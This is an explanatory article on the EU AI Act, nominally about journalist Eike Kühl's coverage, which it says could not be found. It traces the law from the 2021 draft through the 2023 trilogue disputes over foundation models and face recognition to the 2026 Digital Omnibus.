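# Eike Kühl's reporting and commentary on the EU AI Act

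## Eike Kühl, Zeit Online and the AI Act in outline

Eike Kühl is a journalist who writes about digital subjects for the German news site Zeit Online. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it in spring 2024, after a long argument over which uses of AI to ban and how much to require of the companies that build the largest models. German texts call it the "AI Act", the "KI-Gesetz" (AI law) or the "KI-Verordnung" (AI regulation). The last is the most exact, because the act is formally a regulation.

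Zeit Online is the online counterpart of the weekly newspaper *Die Zeit*. According to an older version of Wikipedia's article on *Die Zeit*, a separate company wholly owned by the newspaper's publisher runs the site, which has an independent editorial office. An editorial in the printed weekly is therefore poor evidence of what a writer at the site thinks.

Fifteen searches under Kühl's name found no author profile and no article by him on the AI Act. His exact role and years at Zeit Online are therefore unconfirmed, and the dates, headlines, genres and paywall status of any articles he wrote on the law are unknown. This is weak evidence that he wrote nothing, because the only Zeit Online articles the searches returned dated from June 2026, two years after the law passed. He may well have covered every stage of it. His opinion of the AI Act is also unknown, and his colleagues' articles should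 not be taken to represent it.

### How an EU regulation comes about

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a regulation. It sends its draft to the European Parliament and the Council. In Parliament, which voters elect directly, committees review the text and the full chamber then votes on amendments. In the Council, where ministers of the 27 national governments sit, officials negotiate a common position for the ministers to endorse. There are then three versions of the law, one from each institution.

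Negotiators from the three institutions next meet behind closed doors in what is called a trilogue. They usually work from a table with a column for each institution's version and a fourth for the compromise. The EU treaties do not provide for these meetings, but most EU laws now go through them. The decisive round on the AI Act took place in early December 2023. Schwartmann and Köhler describe it in *GPAI-Modelle und das erste KI-Gesetz der Welt* as a negotiating marathon of almost three days.

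A trilogue deal is provisional. Lawyers and translators go over the wording, and then Parliament and Council must each approve it. Parliament needs a majority of the votes cast. The Council needs at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. To block a law, its opponents need at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the population. Germany, France and Italy, which resisted detailed duties for large models in late 2023, together have close to half of the EU's population, but they would have needed a fourth government to block the AI Act.

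All this makes news reports about EU laws easy to misread. "EU agrees AI rules" would have been a defensible headline for the Council's common line, the trilogue deal and the final votes, but the text was different each time. Specialist publications make mistakes too. The introduction to Aden's *Künstliche Intelligenz menschenrechtlich einhegen* places Parliament's amendments of summer 2023 at the end of the first reading, but that vote fixed Parliament's position for the trilogue, and Parliament finished its first reading only with the vote of March 2024. The date of a journalist's verdict on the law therefore matters a good deal, because praise or criticism from 2021 concerns a draft that had no rules written for the models behind today's chatbots.

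The AI Act is a regulation, so once in force it binds people and companies in every member state directly. A directive would have set a goal that each national parliament had to turn into its own law. Governments still have some work to do under the Act, above all naming the authorities that will enforce it.

### What counts as AI, and the risk tiers

Software must meet the Act's definition of an AI system before its level of risk matters. The definition covers machine-based systems that work with some degree of autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Inference is the main criterion, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules set by people. A spreadsheet that adds up job applicants' points under a personnel department's own rules, such as two points for a degree and one for each year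 of experience, is therefore not an AI system. The definition does cover a program that has learned from past hiring decisions which applicants to prefer.

In *Der EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Kuqi and Mueller (2025) emphasise this definition and the Act's exemptions. That seems right, because software excluded at this stage is never assigned to a tier. The exemptions cover systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes and systems built solely for scientific research. People who use AI outside any professional activity also have no duties as users.

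The Act regulates the remaining systems mainly by their purpose. *Der Artificial Intelligence Act der EU* (Müller, 2022), written while the law was still a draft, opens with a list of uses that shows why, including credit checks by private companies, the screening of job applications, web search and forecasts of whether prisoners will reoffend. These uses can rely on similar statistics, but the harm a mistake does to the person concerned varies greatly. Under the final law, credit scoring and applicant screening carry high-risk duties, while ordinary web search does not. The Act bans forecasts of reoffending based solely on a profile or personality traits, and classes police assessments with a broader basis as high-risk.

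The usual summary has four tiers, though "limited risk" and "minimal risk" are the Commission's labels more than the Act's own legal categories.

At the top are forbidden practices, and social scoring is the standard example. The Act means something fairly specific by it: rating people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, where the rating then leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A city that refused someone a kindergarten place because a score counted unpaid tram fares against them would meet that description. A bank that turns down a loan because the applicant has defaulted on earlier loans normally would not, since the data and the decision belong to the same context. Fines for forbidden practices go up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is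 higher. (Smaller companies face the lower of the two.)

High-risk systems are legal, but only if they meet set duties. Some get this status because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices or lifts. Others get it because their use appears on a list in an annex to the Act, and software that ranks job applicants is on that list. The company that develops such software, the "provider" in the Act's vocabulary, has to

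- manage risks over the product's whole life and check its training data for bias,
- document how the system works and make it keep logs,
- design it so that a human can understand its output and overrule it.

The provider must also assess whether the system meets these requirements before selling it. For recruitment software, the provider does this itself, with no outside inspector, which is a weaker check than the term "high-risk" might suggest. The employer who uses the software, the "deployer", must put competent people in charge of oversight and tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used to help decide about them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

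Listed systems are exempt from this tier if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a narrow preparatory task. A tool that converts applications into a common file format could qualify. Ranking software generally cannot, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and automatically judging a person's suitability from personal data is profiling.

The provider of a chatbot on a shop's website has a much lighter duty. It must design the chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with a machine, unless that is already obvious to a reasonably attentive person. If the same chatbot interviews job applicants and scores their answers, the high-risk requirements apply as well. Because duties can overlap in this way, the popular picture of a pyramid, with each system on exactly one level, is a little misleading.

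The Act sets no special requirements for spam filters. Data protection law still applies to them, and under the version adopted in 2024, companies were also expected to make sure staff working with any kind of AI knew enough about it. Most AI software in everyday use belongs in the same group as spam filters, which is easy to forget when a debate concentrates on face recognition and chatbots.

### Foundation models and general-purpose AI models

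Sorting systems by use works badly for a model that has no particular use. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a large model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. One such model can power a translation tool, a programming assistant and the recruitment software from the example above. When its developer releases it, nobody knows which tier the products built on it will fall into.

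Negotiators spoke of foundation models through most of 2023, but the final law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". The term means a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems or applications. Parliament's June 2023 version covered models "designed for generality of output". The adopted definition depends on what the model can do, so a developer cannot escape the rules by claiming a narrower purpose. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

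Under the AI Act, ChatGPT is an AI system, meaning a product with an interface that people use, while the GPT models it runs on are general-purpose models. Many summaries, including Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024), instead give ChatGPT as an example of a general-purpose model. OpenAI makes both the system and the models, so it has duties for both. A small firm that builds a legal chatbot on someone else's model is normally responsible only for its chatbot, and it depends on the model's developer for the information it needs to meet its own duties.

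The same summary describes the rules for these models as graduated by computing power, which is roughly right. All providers of general-purpose models have basic duties, mainly documentation, with some relief for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities are so advanced that failures or misuse could do harm across the whole EU market. Because these capabilities can't be measured directly, the Act presumes a model has them once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A provider can argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk despite exceeding this threshold, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold that way on other grounds, such as its number of business users.

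## From the Commission's draft to Parliament's position, 2021 to mid-2023

No article by Kühl from these two years has been found, but the texts he would have had to explain are public. The first, the Commission's draft, differed from the final law in several places.

The draft of 21 April 2021 had 85 articles and nine annexes. Palmstorfer, in *Der AI Act*, classes it as product safety law, which explains why it had companies assess risky software against set requirements before selling it. The draft's definition of AI was wider than the final one. It covered software built with any technique listed in an annex, including statistical methods and expert systems, which apply rules written by people. A spreadsheet that adds up job applicants' points might have counted as AI. The draft's ban on social scoring was narrower than the final one and applied only to public authorities and those acting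 for them. The highest fine was €30 million or 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

The Commission based its case for acting on the size of the change it expected from AI. Its communication of the same day, *Förderung eines europäischen Konzepts für künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), opens by predicting that AI will have enormous effects on how people live and work in the coming decades. Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann, in *Die EU als Trendsetter weltweiter KI-Regulierung*, called the draft a globally unique attempt to regulate a new technology as it develops, and compared it with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Verfassungsblog's *Machines Learning the Rule of Law* (2021) argued that the media concentrated on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU laws to become standards elsewhere, and that the draft's protection of the rule of law deserved more attention.

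### The ban on live face recognition and its exceptions

Remote biometric identification means picking people out at a distance by comparing their faces, or other bodily features, with a database. Unlocking a phone with one's face is something else, because the phone only checks whether one person matches one stored image. The draft banned police from using remote identification in "real time", that is, without significant delay, in places open to the public such as streets and railway stations. It then allowed them to do so where strictly necessary for any of these purposes:

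- searching for particular victims of crime, including missing children,
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack,
- finding or identifying suspects of offences on the list used for the European arrest warrant, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

The police could have carried out such searches only in member states that passed a law permitting them. Elsewhere, the ban would have been complete. A court or an independent authority would have had to approve each search in advance, although in urgent cases the police could have started first and asked for approval during the search or afterwards.

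If a child disappeared in Cologne, the police could, with approval and within limits on time and place, compare live camera footage from the main station with her photograph. The software would have to examine the face of everyone who walked past. If 100,000 people passed through each day and it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, officers would have to check about 100 false alarms a day.

Civil-society groups had pressed for firm bans even before the draft appeared, in an open letter of January 2021 that Verfassungsblog cites. They objected that the exceptions would make the ban ineffective. Looking for one person means searching everyone, whatever the purpose. A city that wants to be ready for an abduction must also install suitable cameras and software beforehand, and can then easily extend their use. European Civic Forum's _An die EU-Rechtsgeber*innen_ (2023), an appeal to the EU's lawmakers,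 objected that police already use AI excessively against marginalised communities.

The exception for suspects was the most vulnerable to this criticism. The arrest warrant list has 32 categories of offence, including fraud and product piracy as well as murder and terrorism. In a large city there is nearly always somebody wanted for one of them. The EU's data protection authorities made much the same point in June 2021, when they called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public places. They also objected that the draft's ban covered only recognition in "real time". If police filmed a demonstration on Saturday and identified the participants on Monday, the ban would not have applied, and the draft treated this only as a high-risk use.

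Defenders of the exceptions could point to cases where few people would want to deny police the technology, such as a kidnapping in progress or a warning of an attack on a particular station. They could also argue that the draft was more restrictive than existing EU rules on police data, which allowed biometric processing where it was strictly necessary and national law permitted it, and did not limit live face recognition to a fixed list of purposes. "Emptied" is too strong, since permanent scanning for petty offenders would have been illegal everywhere. But a government that wanted to use live face recognition often could probably have found enough suspects to justify it.

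Some critics feared that the Act might even weaken existing protection. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace analysis suggests EU AI Act could curtail biometrics regulation* reported in April 2022 on an analysis that the law professor Lilian Edwards had written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Edwards based her argument on "maximum harmonisation", the principle that member states may not add stricter rules where an EU law sets the full standard. Because the ban left out private and online spaces, she argued, regulation could become looser than before. This seems unlikely for police use, as the draft let every country refuse to allow it. The argument is stronger for, say, a shop that scans its customers' faces. The draft permitted such systems under conditions, and the harmonised rules might have stopped a national parliament from banning them outright. The shop would still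 have had to comply with the GDPR, which restricts biometric data tightly.

The extent of the EU's power to regulate police work was also open to dispute. The draft was based on the treaty articles on the internal market and data protection, but policing is largely a national matter. Peuker (2023) addressed this problem in *Kompetenzgrenzen der europäischen KI-Regulierung im Bereich der Gefahrenabwehr und Strafverfolgung*, days after Parliament had voted to go much further than the Commission.

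Parliament had shown its direction in October 2021, when it passed a resolution against police face recognition in public places and against predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crimes or offenders. In *Ambitionierter Aufschlag für die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a podcast by the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Fanta, Köver and Dinges treated the resolution as a first important push towards regulation. It had no legal force, but the members who voted for it would later vote on the AI Act.

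### ChatGPT and the missing purpose

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the Commission's draft was more than a year and a half old. The draft assigned duties according to a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. ChatGPT had no single intended purpose. People could use it to write wedding speeches or computer programs, and a personnel manager could use it to rank job applications.

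There were two obvious ways to apply the draft to such a product, and both had bad results. If only the stated purpose counted, the model's developer would have had almost no duties. The small firm that turned the model into recruitment software would have had them instead, although it had never seen the training data and could not check it for bias. If possible uses also counted, nearly every capable text generator would have been high-risk, including one that people used only for wedding speeches.

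Negotiators knew of this gap before ChatGPT drew public attention to it. The Council adopted its common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and the text already had a chapter on "general purpose AI systems". It extended high-risk requirements to systems that could become part of a high-risk product, but left the Commission to work out later how the requirements would apply. A generous exemption let providers avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse.

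ChatGPT gave the problem more political weight. A Bundestag paper from the following year observed that the general public could now see for the first time what AI was already capable of. It also mentioned the open letter of March 2023 in which many computer scientists called for a pause in work on the largest models. Hacker's *Stellungnahme* (2023) records that when the Bundestag's digital committee prepared a hearing on generative AI for 24 May 2023, its first question to the experts was how the AI Act could regulate the technology effectively. In Science Media Center's *Regulierung von KI*, a briefing held the week before Parliament's vote, the moderator still thought the law might pass before the end of the year, but it did not pass until 2024.

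### Volker Wissing's warning

Germany approved the Council's position only with reservations and added a statement that it wanted further changes. In January 2023 its digital minister, Volker Wissing of the liberal FDP, began to warn publicly against relying mainly on bans in the AI Act. He also feared that a majority in the European Parliament was sceptical of AI. The Bundestag paper that records these statements welcomes the warnings but criticises the government for issuing them very late, and says disagreement within the coalition was costing Germany influence in Brussels.

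The complaint about timing is fair. The Council had settled its position the month before, so Wissing could hope to influence only Parliament and the trilogue. His warning was also awkward for his own government, a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and FDP, because its 2021 coalition agreement called for EU law to ban biometric recognition in public places. His general remarks about bans are therefore not evidence that he wanted police to have live face recognition.

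That same month, Zeit Online published an article on the minister, AI and ChatGPT, and the Bundestag paper cites it as a source for the warnings. The site was covering the German side of the dispute by then, but nothing connects the article to Kühl.

### Parliament's position of June 2023

On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It made 771 amendments to the Commission's draft. One removed all the exceptions for real-time biometric identification in public places and extended the ban from the police to everyone. The conservative European People's Party had tried to restore exceptions for cases such as missing children and terrorist attacks, but Parliament rejected its amendments. For recorded footage, Parliament allowed identification only with a court's approval and in connection with a specific serious crime that had already happened. It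 also added bans on predictive policing, on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and on building face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet.

Because foundation models have no specific purpose, Parliament wanted to regulate the models themselves. Before releasing a model, its provider would have had to work with independent experts to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It would also have had to check that its training data was suitable, test the model's performance and security, and give firms building on the model the documentation they needed to meet their own obligations. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have had to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

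These duties applied whatever the model was later used for, so a provider could no longer avoid them with a sentence in the instructions. But they made little distinction by size, so a university group that released a modest open-source model would have faced largely the same list as OpenAI. The final law's threshold for computing power is crude, but it addresses that problem.

German reactions to the vote were predictably divided. KI Bundesverband (2023), the association of German AI companies, said the text showed an "unfounded and disproportionate fear" of a new technology and asked for changes. The Social Democrats in the Bundestag, Wissing's coalition partners, praised the vote as a commitment to European values. Their statement, SPD-Fraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023), said that the text strengthened the position of people affected by AI decisions and also cleared the way for innovation.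 The text was Parliament's opening position in the trilogue, which the vote allowed to begin, as Mienert's *KI-Verordnung* (2023) explained to clients of a German law firm. Parliament entered those talks with a ban without exceptions, while the Council had loosened the Commission's text by dropping the word "imminent" from the exception for threats and adding threats to critical infrastructure.

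## Foundation models, face recognition and the final law, late 2023 to 2024

No article by Kühl on the last months of the negotiations or on the law's later history has turned up, and none of the opinions below are his.

### The deadlock of November 2023

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, so its officials negotiated for all the member states. In October they proposed tiered rules for foundation models. Every provider would have had to document its model and give information to the firms building products with it. Providers of the most capable models would also have had to look for serious risks and let outside specialists attack the model to find weaknesses. Parliament's version had made little distinction by size, but both sides broadly accepted the tiered approach at the trilogue of 24 October.

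The agreement lasted about two weeks. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models of any size, and without their support Spain could hardly claim to speak for the Council. A technical meeting on 10 November broke down over the issue, and Parliament's officials ended it two hours early because there was nothing more to discuss. Time was short because Parliament would stop work in the spring for the European elections of June 2024, and it was unclear whether the next Parliament would want the same law.

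The three governments set out their alternative, which they called "mandatory self-regulation", in a joint paper that became public around 18 November. Every developer of a foundation model would have had to follow a code of conduct and publish a "model card", a short document covering details such as the model's intended uses, limits and results in tests for bias. A supervisory body could have checked the cards. There would have been no penalties at first, but the EU could have added them later if developers kept breaking their codes.

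The governments argued that the risk lies much more in how people use AI than in the technology itself. They also wanted Europe to have its own model developers, and detailed rules cost a young company far more, relative to its size, than they cost Google.

The argument about uses works well for many harms but poorly for faults that arise in training, such as a bias against women. A firm building recruitment software on someone else's model would have had little information about such faults beyond the model card. Critics, including representatives of small businesses, therefore objected that the paper would shift the burden onto the young European companies it was supposed to help. Codes of conduct are also easy to abandon. A developer that falls behind a competitor can weaken its own code, and under the paper it would have faced no penalty for this in the early years.

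### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Mistral, a Paris start-up, was a few months old when the talks broke down. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of its advisers and shareholders. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives attacked Parliament's version of the law. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly in mid-November that the AI Act should regulate products, not models, which was close to what the three governments wrote.

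Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, was Germany's main hope for a language model of its own. On 6 November, four days before the technical meeting broke down, it announced funding of more than $500 million. Economy Minister Robert Habeck attended the announcement in Berlin and told reporters that sovereignty in AI was important. The company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also opposed regulating the models themselves.

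All this shows that the companies had access to the governments and shared their position, but not that they changed the governments' minds. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, had been warning against too many bans since January 2023, before Mistral existed. The suspicion of company influence is stronger for France, where a former minister argued for lighter rules while he held shares in a company that would benefit from them.

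Later events undercut the hope of European independence. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also took a small stake in the company, and some members of Parliament publicly questioned whose interests had been presented to them. That September Andrulis said that a European language model was not enough to sustain a business, and Aleph Alpha turned to software that helps customers use AI models, including other companies' models.

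### What the negotiators agreed on models

The last trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December. Science Media Center Germany (2023) had scheduled a press briefing for the next day to discuss the results, but there were none yet. The media were already reporting a deal on foundation models, and the negotiators had moved on to face recognition. They adjourned after 22 hours, met again on 8 December and finished shortly before midnight.

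Under the compromise, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must

- keep technical documentation for the authorities,
- give firms that build on the model the information they need,
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law,
- publish a summary of the material used in training.

The first two duties do not apply to open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

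A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations was presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider would bear these extra duties. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the tokens (word fragments) in its training text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly a twelfth of the threshold. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, whose comments appear in the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, thought that only OpenAI's GPT-4 was above the threshold in December 2023, although Google had published no figure for Gemini.

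So the upper tier was unlikely to affect Mistral and Aleph Alpha for the time being. But more than one company had soon exceeded the threshold. On 23 July 2024, eleven days after the EU published the law, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had taken about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The Commission can change the threshold and will probably have to do so repeatedly. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, a scholarly analysis from August 2024, credits the law with making regulation proactive rather than reactive but questions how future-proof and enforceable it is.

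The three governments got their codes, but with a weaker role. A provider can follow an approved code of practice to show that it meets its legal duties, but those duties apply even if it refuses to sign. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed it and Meta refused. A company in Meta's position would have faced no fine at first under the paper of November 2023, whereas the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission could only start imposing these fines in August 2026.

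German industry disagreed about how bad the deal was. Bitkom (2023), the main association of the digital industry, called it a "Schaufenster-Erfolg", a shop-window success, and said the rules on generative AI went too far. KI Bundesverband's *EU AI Act* (2023) welcomed the prospect of legal certainty and was milder than the association's response to Parliament's text in June. Shrishak's complaint was the opposite of Bitkom's, that most general-purpose models would face little beyond transparency duties. He seems closer to the truth for a company of Aleph Alpha's size in 2023, while Bitkom's complaint makes more sense for one that also sells high-risk systems.

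### Face recognition in the final text

Parliament gave up its complete ban on live face recognition. The final law lets police use it in public places for broadly the same purposes as the Commission's draft did, but the exception for suspects is narrower. The draft covered the 32 categories of offence in the European arrest warrant, if the maximum sentence was at least three years. The final law has its own list of 16 and raises that threshold to four years. The new list includes murder, rape and armed robbery but omits fraud and product piracy.

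The final law also tightens the procedure. Police must assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. If they start without approval in an emergency, they must request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, called a ban with such exceptions a "guidebook" for using the technology. Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-society groups, said the EU had taken its first steps to legalise live face recognition. That slightly overstates the change, because each country can still refuse to allow it, but a government that wants live recognition now has an EU-approved model to copy. Opponents of the technology later complained in a Bundestag motion that Germany's bill for implementing the Act contained no restrictions on biometric identification and that the interior ministry had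 meanwhile drafted wide new powers.

The rules for searching recorded footage are much looser, although Daniel Leufer of Access Now pointed out that such searches can also reveal where a person went the day before. Parliament had wanted to limit them to serious crimes, but the final law allows them for any criminal offence, provided the search is targeted. Police looking for a particular suspect need approval within 48 hours, but they need none for the initial identification of someone whose face was recorded at the scene.

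In *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, published on netzpolitik.org just after the deal, Henning documented what the governments had asked for in the talks, including searches of recorded footage, emotion recognition and software that sorts people by ethnicity. They got much of this. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, so police and border guards may use it under the high-risk rules. The ban on inferring people's race from biometric data has exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data and for police work. Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation, added that the ban on predictive policing leaves out programs that forecast where crimes will happen, although police across Europe use them widely.

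The German government had reason to be disappointed on both big disputes. It had wanted codes of conduct for foundation models but got legal duties, and its coalition agreement had called for a European ban on biometric recognition in public places. Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023) noted at once that the deal differed in places from what the government wanted.

### From the deal to the law

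Many details were still open in December. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament press release announcing the deal, gives the lowest of the maximum fines as €7.5 million or 1.5 percent of turnover, but the final law lowered the percentage to 1. The wording on biometrics caused more trouble. Table.Media reported that Svenja Hahn, who had followed the negotiations for Parliament's liberal group and belonged to Wissing's party, called it "unspeakable" that the Spanish presidency had let the text depart from the deal on crucial points.

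The three governments could still have blocked the law in the Council if a fourth had joined them. President Emmanuel Macron complained in December that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce. By 25 January 2024, a speaker at Science Media Center Germany's press briefing *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024) thought their resistance had very likely failed and called the text imperfect but better than no rules. Wissing announced Germany's agreement five days later. On 2 February the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously. Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) observed that the vote ended fears that Germany, France and Italy might still stop the law.

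Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August, though most of it did not apply yet. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for new general-purpose models in August 2025, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

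### The Digital Omnibus

Companies were to meet the high-risk duties largely by following technical standards, but the standards were late. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend the Act, on 19 November 2025. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk deadline. It moved the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Other rules still started to apply in August 2026, as Bergt (2026) reported in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*, an article in the daily newspaper *taz* with a headline about watermarks for AI images.

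The postponement has led to a situation that nobody argued for in 2023. France, Germany and Italy wanted to regulate uses of AI and regulate the models only lightly. The duties for models now apply, but employers can use applicant-ranking software whose developers don't have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, but neither requires developers to have the software assessed before selling it.

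It also means that one of the main criticisms of the 2023 deal remains untested. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, warned that developers would have a say in whether their own systems counted as high-risk, and Jacobin (2024) made the same complaint after the law had passed. The Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested making developers prove that a system was not high-risk by submitting an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. Once the rules apply, it should become clearer whether many companies will avoid them by classifying their own systems as not high-risk.

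In December 2023, Julia Slupska of Glitch, a British charity that works against online abuse, welcomed the duty to label deepfakes but pointed out that a label does little for a woman whose face somebody has put into a pornographic video. Legislators later used the Digital Omnibus to ban "nudification" apps, which generate fake nude pictures of real people. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.
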